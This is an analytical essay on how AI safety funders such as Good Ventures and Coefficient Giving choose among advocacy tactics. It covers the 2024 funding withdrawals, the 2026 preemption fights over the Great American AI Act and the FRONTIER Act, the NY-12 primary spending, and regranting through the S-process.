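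Company staff differ even more from the participants in these experiments. They know the field well and are less likely to mistake Redwood Research for Stop AI, but they can also look up who funds both, which an ordinary voter won't do. They experience a blockade as aimed at them, while the participants read about disruption that inconvenienced other people. Many staff also worry about AI risk, and in one of Dasch and colleagues' experiments, sympathetic people reacted more strongly to tactics. That could make some employees more willing to deal with moderates and others angrier at everyone involved.

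The most useful missing experiment would give people the same description of an AI policy group and vary two facts: whether another group blocks company doors, and whether the two groups share a main funder. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 1,600 people for a simple comparison, and more to test whether a shared funder changes the effect. Recruiting that many people is easy among the general public but nearly impossible among congressional aides or AI company employees. A survey of 200 aides would reliably detect only an effect almost three times as large. But a funder worried about losing access is worried about large effects, so a survey of that size would still be worth running before the first grant to a disruptive group.

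## The areas Good Ventures stopped funding, and preference presented as strategy

A funder may refuse to pay for a blockade because it expects insiders to lose access as a result, or because its donors would hate to be connected with one. Outsiders see the same refusal either way. Some critics suspect that large funders often avoid tactics because their donors find them distasteful or embarrassing, and then tell other people, and perhaps themselves, that the tactics don't work.

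The complaint is that donors misdescribe their reasons for avoiding a tactic, not that they dislike it. This matters when other people follow their lead. In a 2024 forum thread about *An update from Good Ventures*, one participant said they had met people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget split as a guide to using their own money or time. If a dominant funder dislikes campaigns and mistakes that dislike for evidence that they fail, smaller donors who don't share the dislike may avoid campaigns too.

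Embarrassment can also do strategic harm. If a scandal makes a senator distrust the whole field, that counts toward the damage that outsider grants do to insider work (s in the worked example), but the donors' own discomfort doesn't. One newspaper story can cause both, so even honest donors may find it hard to say which one drove their decision.

### What Good Ventures left in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one program. *An update from Good Ventures* explains that its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to fund fewer areas, ones in which they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures added that the decision was "not reflective of the value" of the work in those areas and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities. It did not name the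 areas, and Berger named only one, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to take up.

Moskovitz then spent hours answering questions in the forum thread. He had cut where he found "low conviction + highest pain potential". He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. By pain he meant bad press, but also the attention, energy and political influence that every area used up, which he considered scarcer than money. He was also tired of finding that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to keep trusting Open Philanthropy's judgment, and he preferred to forgo some of the good his money could do.

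Moskovitz gave an example of how little control he had over what people blamed him for. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Many people in the city still held Moskovitz responsible, and a public statement barely helped.

The simplest form of the accusation fails here. Good Ventures said openly that it would stop funding good work, and it did not claim to have found the work ineffective. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision without deferring to his staff on the pros and cons. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, suggested that the staff would lose a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, and Berger agreed with that description.

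But Moskovitz would not explain specific decisions, because he expected people to use each detail against him. He chose to be "less legible", so others had to work out for themselves which areas Good Ventures had stopped funding.

### Todd's list of the gaps

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, published his own list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* names many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital minds, the rationality community (people around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately, many of them worried about AI) and outreach to high schools. Grantees added to Todd's account in another forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. In October 2025, Berger announced a partial reversal.

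| Area | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Farmed insects | The Navigation Fund, another grantmaker, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' work through 2026 |
| Other invertebrates and wild animals | Rethink Priorities had no secure replacement for its projects |
| Digital minds | Good Ventures became open to it again in October 2025 |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range in October 2025, case by case |
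| Rationality community | Lightcone faced a major shortfall in January 2025 |
| High school outreach | Non-Trivial, one such program, had a $1 million gap in January 2025 |

Todd also listed work that Good Ventures funded only partly or not at all for other reasons. One example was think tanks abroad that didn't want to appear influenced by an American foundation. He guessed that many groups in all these categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to get a grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. The fund gave out more than $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left gaps. Todd called the heavy reliance on Good Ventures, even among groups it liked, "an extreme degree of centralisation".

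None of Todd's categories covers protest or pressure on companies. The closest is political campaigns, and he attributed the funding gap there to the law. The withdrawals therefore show how this funder handles its preferences, but not that distaste explains its small role in outsider work on AI. The couple's money also paid for farm animal groups that protested outside grocery stores, which is evidence against a general dislike of confrontation.

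### Muehlhauser and Habryka

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned a group down were wrong, and that staff often liked the work but thought another funder would suit it better. He added that the staff advised more than 20 other philanthropists and, in the past year, had helped move tens of millions of dollars from those philanthropists to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

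He also denied that grantees had to agree with the funder. He said Open Philanthropy had supported hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Several grantees regularly criticized AI companies, though Muehlhauser thought this happened too rarely. Asked for examples, he posted about 30 in January 2025, nearly all of them posts by individuals on X. He withdrew two that were by journalists Open Philanthropy had not funded. The rest show that people could take its money and criticize AI companies in public, but they are little evidence of whether it would pay an organization to campaign against one.

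Muehlhauser called policy work aimed at conservatives "especially urgent and neglected" and said his team recommended it to "several funders". A reader named Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not said Good Ventures was one of them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, though he said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed. Another reader asked which kinds but got no answer in the thread.

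Even so, Muehlhauser did not think the limits should affect people's plans much. Other donors had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, for such work, and years of searching had turned up only a few proposals good enough to recommend.

Habryka rejected this. He thought Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do good work on the political right, partly because of its own earlier choices. He also thought Good Ventures' reluctance to fund groups on the right discouraged people from founding them. He estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said the estimate was wrong, especially for his own team, and Habryka conceded that he knew much less about that team's grants.

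Habryka had claimed elsewhere that Open Philanthropy avoided anything even slightly right of center. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, other participants offered counterexamples, including immigration work at the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian movement, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union. These disprove the broadest version of his claim. But neither grant was for AI policy, and the 2021 grant came before Good Ventures changed course.

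### How a funder can cause a shortage of proposals

Muehlhauser's report of a shortage is probably honest, but his team can judge only the proposals it sees. Suppose 20 people could each start a good conservative policy group, but would quit their jobs to do it only if they thought the chance of funding was at least one in three. All 20 would apply if they thought the chance was one in two, but none would if they heard it was one in five. The funder would then have unspent money and sincerely believe that there are few good ideas. A false rumor would have the same effect. Habryka's exaggeration may have put some people off, and Open Philanthropy had published little about its real limits that could have corrected it.

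The same thing could happen to campaign groups. An experienced organizer who assumes that Coefficient Giving will never fund a campaign against an AI company will work on something else, and Coefficient Giving will hear only from amateurs.

Technical safety research shows how quickly proposals can appear. Before the funder expanded its grantmaking in this area, Favaloro, who makes grants there, wrote that a lack of staff had held back spending. Yet when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. It hired more people and planned an open call for applications. Its grants then more than tripled in 2025 with, by its own account, no loss of quality. Better AI models explain some of the growth, but the funder had probably caused part of the shortage itself.

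Conservative policy work may be different. Open Philanthropy already had an open call for AI governance proposals, and Muehlhauser invited applications from people Good Ventures would not fund. That is evidence of a real shortage, although fewer people will answer an open call if they believe the main donor has ruled them out.

Coefficient Giving can use the October 2025 change to check whether Good Ventures' reluctance had been keeping founders away or good ideas were scarce. If reluctance was the cause, good right-of-center proposals should have increased more in 2026 than other policy proposals did. If good ideas were scarce, the number of good right-of-center proposals should have changed little. Coefficient Giving presumably has these numbers and could publish them without naming any applicant.

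### Staff and grantees who adapt to the donor

Habryka also expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be least accurate where Good Ventures had strong opinions related to its reputation. Staff who keep recommending grants that the donors dislike will lose the donors' trust, so they have a reason to judge such grants less promising. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he said that a project also had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, staff would reject more projects than the donors wanted them to.

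A preference could plausibly turn into an apparent finding this way without anyone lying. But Habryka's organization had lost its funding, and he gave no estimates from before and after the change to compare. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. A commenter on the episode objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly said reputation was only one of his reasons.

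Grantees adapt as well. Some groups in effective altruism have reportedly changed strategy after a few sentences of feedback from a funder, without asking anyone else. A group that drops a campaign to keep its grant may not want to think it did so for money, and its staff may eventually come to sincerely believe the campaign was a bad idea. A funder that then consults its grantees will hear its own preference repeated by people who seem independent. The disagreements Muehlhauser described show that this doesn't happen to everyone, but they were mostly about AI. People can argue freely with a funder about AI and still avoid tactics that would embarrass it.

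### The donors' right to refuse

Jason, the reader who had spotted the missing name, thought it was generally wrong to criticize donors for declining to fund work that conflicts with their values. He asked only that a funder as important as Good Ventures say clearly what it won't fund. Someone who cares about a neglected area could then decide to earn money and donate to it instead of looking for a job in it.

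Letting donors follow their values also has a practical advantage, because a donor who funds a tactic reluctantly is likely to leave as soon as it attracts bad press. The groups that lost grants in 2024 suffered partly because Moskovitz had, by his own account, deferred to his advisers "for a really long time" on areas he was unsure about. A campaign group will probably get more bad press than most, so it has good reason to prefer a smaller donor who believes in it.

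This defense works only if other donors exist. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he had built to help other donors give. In the same thread as Berger's announcement, Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. A funder that claims the right to refuse grants should at least not hinder other donors who would make them.

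### Why diversifying doesn't remove the preference

A funder that commits to a mix of tactics can still present its preferences as strategy, because somebody has to decide which tactics count as different. Suppose a funder divides $100 million equally among technical research, model evaluations, policy papers, fellowships and outside campaigns. The campaigns get $20 million. If it instead divides the money equally among insider, outsider and disruptive tactics, the outsider and disruptive tactics together get about $67 million. Either way, the funder can truthfully say that it split its money evenly among different approaches, so a funder that dislikes campaigns will prefer the first list.

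The funder also has to decide how much money each tactic should get. In the worked example, outsiders got 31 percent because the funder thought insider work was 60 percent likely to be what was needed. If dislike of outsiders raises that estimate to 80 percent, their share falls to 6 percent. If the original estimate was right, the chance of success drops from 21.6 to 20.4 percent. Nobody would notice so small a loss, and the funder could still call itself diversified, but the outsiders would have lost four-fifths of their money.

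Backing the best tactic has the same weakness, because it relies on the same estimates. Diversifying limits the damage if those estimates are wrong, since even 6 percent lets a few groups keep working and show what they can do. But a funder gets that benefit only if it includes tactics it dislikes, which are the ones it is most tempted to leave out.

### Tests that separate preference from strategy

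A funder that refuses a kind of work on strategic grounds can write down what harm it expects, to whom, by when and with what probability. Unlike "it would look bad," a prediction such as "two of our grantees will lose access to congressional offices within a year" is useful because it could turn out to be false.

Moskovitz came closest to such a prediction when he agreed that research on digital minds makes people associate AI safety with films like *The Terminator*. He soon withdrew the remark, saying readers had misunderstood it. Another participant in the thread pointed out that most of the past year's bad press about effective altruism concerned areas Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz replied that doing less would still attract less criticism. He had tried to be more selective, but could not tell from a proposal which grants he would regret. The Boudin case supports him, because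 he could hardly have foreseen it in 2019. A funder can still make predictions about a whole category, such as how many of its next ten grants will cause serious trouble.

It can also state in advance what evidence would change its mind. Moskovitz said he could be convinced about insects, but didn't say what would convince him. In 2025, Good Ventures became willing again to consider funding work on digital minds and more conservative policy work, but Berger's announcement gave no reason for the change. Good Ventures may have learned something, had more attention to spare, or seen that Republicans now controlled Washington. If it had written down its conditions in 2024, outsiders could tell which of these led to the change.

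The same standard should apply to insider failures. The OpenAI grant tied Open Philanthropy to a company that some of its own grantees now attack, and the influence it bought did not last. Open Philanthropy was right not to give up on insider work as a result, since one bad outcome is weak evidence about a whole category, just as one obnoxious speaker at a conference is weak evidence about a whole community. Moskovitz could answer that the rationality community had disappointed him many times, which would be a strong answer if someone had counted the disappointments from both the community and insider work.

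Publishing a list of exclusions is the easiest test to pass, and Good Ventures has not passed it. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy gave only one example, conservative groups, and added that the limits had shifted over time. A useful list would also give the kind of reason for each exclusion, because other donors should take an exclusion as a warning if the funder thinks the work is harmful, but not if Moskovitz and Tuna simply don't want to answer for it. Such a list would give critics something to quote, and its boundaries would sometimes be unclear. But Moskovitz was criticized anyway, and without a list founders had to rely on rumor.

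For outsider work on AI, Coefficient Giving could start by stating whether Good Ventures would pay for a lawful campaign against an AI company and, if not, whether the staff would recommend one to other donors. Muehlhauser wants more criticism of the companies, which suggests that some staff might. If Coefficient Giving doesn't answer, critics can point to Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic as the real reason, and it has little on record to prove them wrong.

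## Message discipline in the American AI policy fights of 2025 and 2026

Funders sometimes turn down an advocacy group because they think another voice in Washington would make the others harder to hear. A funder with this view should pay for a single coalition with an agreed message, since a funder that diversifies its tactics may pay for groups that contradict each other in front of the same lawmakers.

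### The case for one request

The director of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. One coalition could use that time to explain one bill, while five groups with five bills would get about five minutes each, and the staffer would still have to decide which of them to believe.

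Opponents can also exploit rival requests. If one safety group wants the government to license powerful models and another only wants companies to publish safety reports, a company's lobbyist can praise the less demanding request as the sensible one, or tell lawmakers to wait until the experts agree. A legislator who grants the first group's request may face attacks from the second for giving in. Splitting money between rival campaigns also wastes it when a campaign achieves little until it is large, as with winning a vote in Congress.

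The best recent example of message discipline is the fight over state AI laws in 2025. Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have overridden most of those laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing" (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). AI safety groups joined unions, child safety groups and conservative populists in opposing it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The allies all wanted the moratorium rejected, and they didn't need to agree about anything else until somebody offered them a deal.

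### What the June draft offered

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It paired federal safety rules with preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), companies that develop the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million a year would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire a licensed outside organization to check their safety work twice a year. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

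Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI anyone had introduced. Existing state laws can do little about a company that follows them halfheartedly. Elon Musk's xAI satisfies California's law with a cursory account of how it handles risk. Illinois will require audits, but companies pay their own auditors and the law gives nobody explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. The draft would have let federal officials set minimum standards for safety reports and revoke auditors' licenses.

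Even so, Bullock judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode too many state laws. It applied to any law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, and he expected courts to judge a law by its effect rather than its name. The Supreme Court once treated a California ban on selling certain meat as a rule for slaughterhouses, which states had no power to make. By the same reasoning, a state rule for children's chatbots could be overridden if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock worried more about laws that states had not yet written. States have passed AI safety laws far more easily than Congress has, and the draft would have stopped them from responding to new dangers through about 2029.

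He thought safety groups should accept a narrower trade, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk would replace only state rules on the same subject. He expected that an overwhelming majority of people in AI safety would then support the bill or stay neutral.

### Why Americans for Responsible Innovation fought it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson of Oklahoma, gave its fullest reasons for opposing a ban on state rules for AI development in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). Only a model's developer can change how it was trained, and training records are often the only evidence of why something went wrong. ARI therefore concluded that the ban would weaken laws on discrimination, hiring, child safety, the copying of artists' voices, and catastrophic risk. The paper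 discusses catastrophic risk last of these five subjects.

MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that Carson called the draft a "generational mistake" and said it would turn the floor under state laws into a ceiling. ARI wrote that it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just for falling short of what it wanted, but objected that this one restricted the states without setting any substantive requirements for model safety. That objection seems unfair, since the draft includes compulsory outside audits and daily fines, though Bullock also found it unclear what a company would have to do if its auditor judged its precautions inadequate. ARI and Bullock largely agreed on how far preemption would reach.

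ARI began running ads in Massachusetts a few days before the sponsors published the draft. With groups such as Public Citizen and Encode, it gathered thousands of petitions from voters there. It also publicized a letter against preemption from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states, according to MacKenzie in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the ads ignored its safety benefits and tied preemption to murders and school shootings; one ad ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

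Leicht gives two reasons for the campaign. ARI and its allies expected a better deal later, as states passed more laws and voters came to care more about AI. They had also committed to the coalition that defeated the moratorium, and its unions and child safety groups would never have traded preemption for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. If he is right, message discipline required a large sacrifice, because the safety groups kept their allies by leaving out of their ads the danger that had brought most of these groups into politics.

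He concedes that the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway. If a law worth 10 units of good has a 5 percent chance of passing, blocking it loses only half a unit of expected good. He thinks the greater harm comes later, when a politician with an unusual idea for making AI safe remembers what happened to Trahan and keeps quiet.

### The narrower bill in July

Leicht wrote before the sponsors answered their critics. On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes almost the trade Bullock had asked for.

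| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Only those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Outside checks | Twice a year for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers, and continuing assessment for the very largest |
| If a model is dangerous | Unclear what a bad audit would lead to | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it |
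| Whistleblowers | Some protection | No provision |

*AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act incorporated feedback from early critics. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the changes but objected that preemption would now be permanent and start immediately, while a working market of outside auditors would take years to develop.

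It is hard to say who deserves credit for narrowing the June text. ARI ran attack ads. Bullock praised the federal rules and explained how to fix the rest. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption. Their tones and arguments differed, but all wanted the draft to override fewer state laws. So a coalition may need to agree on its request more than on its message. The evidence is thin, since the sponsors had published the text for comment and might have narrowed it without the ads.

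Leicht also wondered how many cosponsors the campaign had scared away. The campaign did not drive off any of the six representatives who released the draft, since all six sponsored the July bill. But in September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed only those six, and the bill was pending in committee. Fear of ads may have kept others away, though Congress was slow with AI bills of every kind. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

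### New York's 12th district

A Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026, was the most expensive test of the argument for concentrating money. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's safety law for developers of powerful models, was running to replace Representative Jerry Nadler. His law had angered Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). The group wants lighter regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent millions against Bores before groups partly funded by Anthropic came to his defense (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, Nadler's choice, who got 39 percent of the vote.

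Fortune (2026) reports that super PACs that favor AI safety spent $19 million for Bores and that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. City & State (2026), citing Politico's count, gives about $18 million and $8 million. Gothamist reports more than $39 million in outside spending of all kinds, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg for Lasher, who once worked for him. These figures are consistent, since the $19 million, $8 million and $10 million add up to $37 million, which leaves about $2 million for everyone else.

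Part of the $19 million came from Public First, the Anthropic-backed network connected to ARI. Another part came from a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic and who had pledged $3.5 million a week before the vote.

Outside groups spent about $18 million against Bores or for his main rival, Lasher, including $10 million from Bloomberg. The safety side spent almost exactly as much for Bores. Leicht takes the race as a sign that opponents can cancel out a focused spending effort with a fraction of the money, but that holds only if Bloomberg's money is left out. Because spending was about equal and Lasher was the favorite, with the retiring congressman's support, this one defeat is weak evidence about whether concentrated money works.

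The people who spent the money could also say that winning the seat was only part of the aim. Leicht reports their argument that if nobody had defended Bores, Leading the Future would have gained a reputation like that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for ending the careers of politicians its donors dislike. It is unclear whether the defense prevented this. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) did not interpret the result as a sign that future candidates would avoid supporting AI safety, but Leicht thinks candidates are already learning from the fight to avoid AI altogether. Comparing the number of state legislators who sponsor AI safety bills in 2027 with the number in 2026 would give a rough answer.

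Lasher's victory speech suggests another drawback. He told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The safety side had spent money on a contest over how much to regulate AI, but the winner described it as a fight between two companies.

### Leicht's case against a single strategy

Leicht bluntly states the case for consolidation before he answers it. On that view, Democrats will lead on regulating technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion. Donors should therefore join the existing coalition or spend their money on malaria nets instead. His reply that campaign money brings diminishing returns relies heavily on the New York race.

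His better reply is that nobody yet knows what the one request should be. The field has no settled policy, no proven way of presenting it and no obvious champion in Congress. Agreeing on a message now means committing everything to a guess, and a law that passes may still fail to prevent a disaster. This weakens the comparison with the egg campaigns, whose organizers knew that hens were better off outside cages before they all asked for the same thing.

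Leicht also argues that a few organizations with the same donors and the same wider politics make an easy target. He would rather have a separate group for each political camp, so that a security hawk, a pro-business moderate and a left-wing populist could each explain to their own voters why an AI bill is good. The New York race only partly supports his argument. Leading the Future went after Bores because of his law, and would probably have done so however many groups supported him. But Lasher could dismiss the spending in one sentence because voters could trace so much of it to one company.

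In July, Public First Action, an existing group, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Leicht would expect this to fall short, because he thinks candidates on the right will avoid donors with roots in the Democratic establishment. If the project wins over Republicans who had refused to meet the older groups, a funder could get much of the variety Leicht wants without starting new organizations.

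New groups would take time to build. Leicht thinks they need some record in Washington, senior people whom politicians already trust, and poll-tested messages. He wants established philanthropies to start looking for founders now. Coefficient Giving could pay for much of that. But starting with its money would give a conservative group the association Leicht wants it to avoid, so Coefficient Giving may help more by finding founders than by funding them.

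### The Center for AI Policy

Some of the consolidation in Washington happened because groups ran out of money. The Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophic risk and proposed that the government license powerful models. In about two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. It closed in 2025 for lack of funds. Open Philanthropy's public list of grants includes none to the center, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it.

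A former staff member blamed the closure partly on funders who set too high a bar for advocacy and were more comfortable with research. After talking to people who knew the funders, the same person gave more weight to the group's own mistakes. It had hired too fast, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two of its founding team early. So the closure is poor evidence that funders won't pay for blunt advocacy.

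But the funders reportedly also feared that a weaker group would use up lawmakers' time that a better group could have used, which is the argument for message discipline. The former staff member answered that interest in AI safety grows as more people talk about it, and gave the example of Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at one of the center's events and later attended events held by others. Foster was already interested enough to speak, so the example is weak evidence. Neither side seems to have counted meetings. A funder could ask its grantees whether congressional offices that had met one safety group were more or less likely to agree to meet another.

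The other worry was that advocacy can backfire by making AI a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. Supporters of advocacy replied that AI would become a political issue with or without safety groups. That is a fair answer to a funder who hopes to keep AI out of politics, but it doesn't show that any particular group will make things better.

The same person put direct advocacy at about 2.5 percent of AI safety spending, or $20 million a year, with a wide margin of error. That assumes total spending of $800 million. The estimates for 2025 add up to only about $555 million, and 2.5 percent of that would be $14 million. Either way, super PACs spent about as much on Bores in one primary as the whole field spent on a year of ordinary advocacy.

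If lawmakers hear only one message because the other groups have closed, that shows only that funders approved of it. It may still be the best message, but nobody has compared it with the one the Center for AI Policy would have kept delivering.

### The charge of a single network

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, have presented AI safety groups as one network built with one funder's money. Most of the field's philanthropic funding in 2025 did come from Coefficient Giving.

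This doesn't mean the funder directs what the groups do. The money in the Bores race came largely from Anthropic and Larsen, and the Center for AI Policy lobbied for two years with money from other donors. But critics seldom need to prove that a funder directed a group. Open Philanthropy gave ARI $3 million in August 2024. There is no public evidence that Moskovitz had any say in the Massachusetts ads two years later, but someone who disliked them could blame him for them, as people in San Francisco blamed him for Chesa Boudin.

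Funding protesters as well as insiders would strengthen this attack. A critic could then say that the same billionaire pays for both the expert who briefs a senator and the crowd outside the senator's office, and so has bought the public demand the expert describes. This would hurt the protesters most, because a march is supposed to show that ordinary people care without being paid to. British ministers used a shared donor in a similar way to tie Labour to Just Stop Oil.

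Lawful campaigns would probably add only modest damage. Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made their case against a field made up mostly of researchers and policy experts, so a funder that avoids protest still faces the charge. Blockades would do more damage because critics could link the funder to an arrest.

Disclosing grants does less damage than hiding them, even though it doesn't persuade critics and helps them map the funder's network. Coefficient Giving already publishes many of its grants. Suppose a disclosed grant to a protest group always loses the funder's insider grantees 1 unit of goodwill, while a secret one loses them 5 units if a reporter finds it and none otherwise. Disclosure is then better whenever the chance of discovery is above 20 percent, and the chance is surely higher than that for a funder whose grants hostile writers already study. The funder would often have to disclose by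 choice, since a 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors in public.

A senator's aide who wants to know whether a group speaks for itself would learn less from the amount of a grant than from the share of the group's budget that the funder provides, whether the funder sees the group's plans in advance, and whether the group has ever publicly opposed another of the funder's grantees. A group that gets 15 percent of its money from Coefficient Giving can truthfully say that it would exist without that funder, but full disclosure by a group that gets 80 percent would mostly confirm what the critics say.

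## Letting other people choose: regranting, the S-process and independent donors

A funder that distrusts its own judgment about tactics can give part of its budget to people who judge them differently. Coefficient Giving would choose those people, and they would decide whether to fund a protest march, for example. It could also refer the march's organizers to another donor. AI safety already has several arrangements of this kind. They offer a middle course between choosing a deliberate mix of tactics and backing a few favorites, though most of them add decision-makers, which introduces some of the unilateralist's curse.

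### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes Jaan Tallinn's money through the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Applicants first request a quick "speculation grant" from one of the fund's trusted individuals, and those who get one are guaranteed a place in the main round. Evaluators then draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good they think its next dollar would do at each level of funding, and they discuss and revise these curves. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values the next dollar spent as each one advises.

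Software combines the two sets of curves. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, the evaluators take turns, and on each turn some money goes to the applicant whose next dollar that evaluator values most. The funder can see how trusting different people would change the grants, and can adjust the amounts before paying.

In this invented example, two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each and spend it $50,000 at a time. The table shows how much each of them values each additional $50,000.

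| Next $50,000 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Insider group, first | 10 | 6 |
| Insider group, second | 9 | 5 |
| Insider group, third | 8 | 4 |
| Insider group, fourth | 7 | 3 |
| Protest group, first | 0 | 8 |
| Protest group, second | 0 | 3 |

Ana starts by giving $50,000 to the insider group. Ben values the protest group's first $50,000 at 8 and the insider group's second $50,000 at 5, so he funds the protest group. Ana gives the rest of her money to the insider group. Ben now values a second payment to the protest group at 3 and a third payment to the insider group at 4, so he funds the insider group. The insider group ends up with $150,000 and the protest group with $50,000.

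If the software had averaged the two evaluators' scores instead, the insider group would have received everything, because even its fourth payment has an average score of 5, while the protest group's first payment averages only 4. A vote can be even harsher on the protest group. If nine evaluators agreed with Ana and one agreed with Ben, the protest group would lose nine to one. Under the S-process, if each evaluator had $50,000, it would still get $50,000 from the one who supports it.

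Ben's favorite, the protest group, can also keep its grant if the funder trusts him less. With budgets of $150,000 for Ana and $50,000 for Ben, the result is the same as before, because Ben cuts his lowest priority first. The protest group loses money only if Ben's budget falls below $50,000, and it gets nothing if nobody invites him.

### What the 2025 round funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that the process is meant to favor projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". Twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million in grants that year. Six worked on the main track, three on applications about freedom and three on applications about fairness, though they often crossed these boundaries. The fund also added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone else's scores and directed only about a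 tenth of the money.

The three freedom evaluators accounted for all but $46,000 of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. They also accounted for $504,000 of the $516,000 recommended for Encode, which later campaigned against the Great American AI Act. Neither group would have received anything under the simulated average, in which the largest recommendations went to FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a center for AI journalism.

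These figures show how much a few evaluators can do for a group when the others give it almost nothing. They don't prove that the average evaluator would have rejected MIRI or Encode. Once the enthusiasts have funded a group, the others value additional funding for it less, so the average evaluator may have found better uses for the money.

### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which opens a version of the S-process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund and say how much they would give each before moving to the next. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both. When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. For a $300,000 project, a funder with $5 million would pay $100,000 and one with $10 million would pay $200,000.

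Nobody can block a grant that somebody else wants to make. The platform accepts applications from individuals, companies, foreign groups and 501(c)(4)s, so the legal limits on a private foundation don't have to apply to every grant. It charges 3 percent, and evaluators earn another 2 percent of the money they direct.

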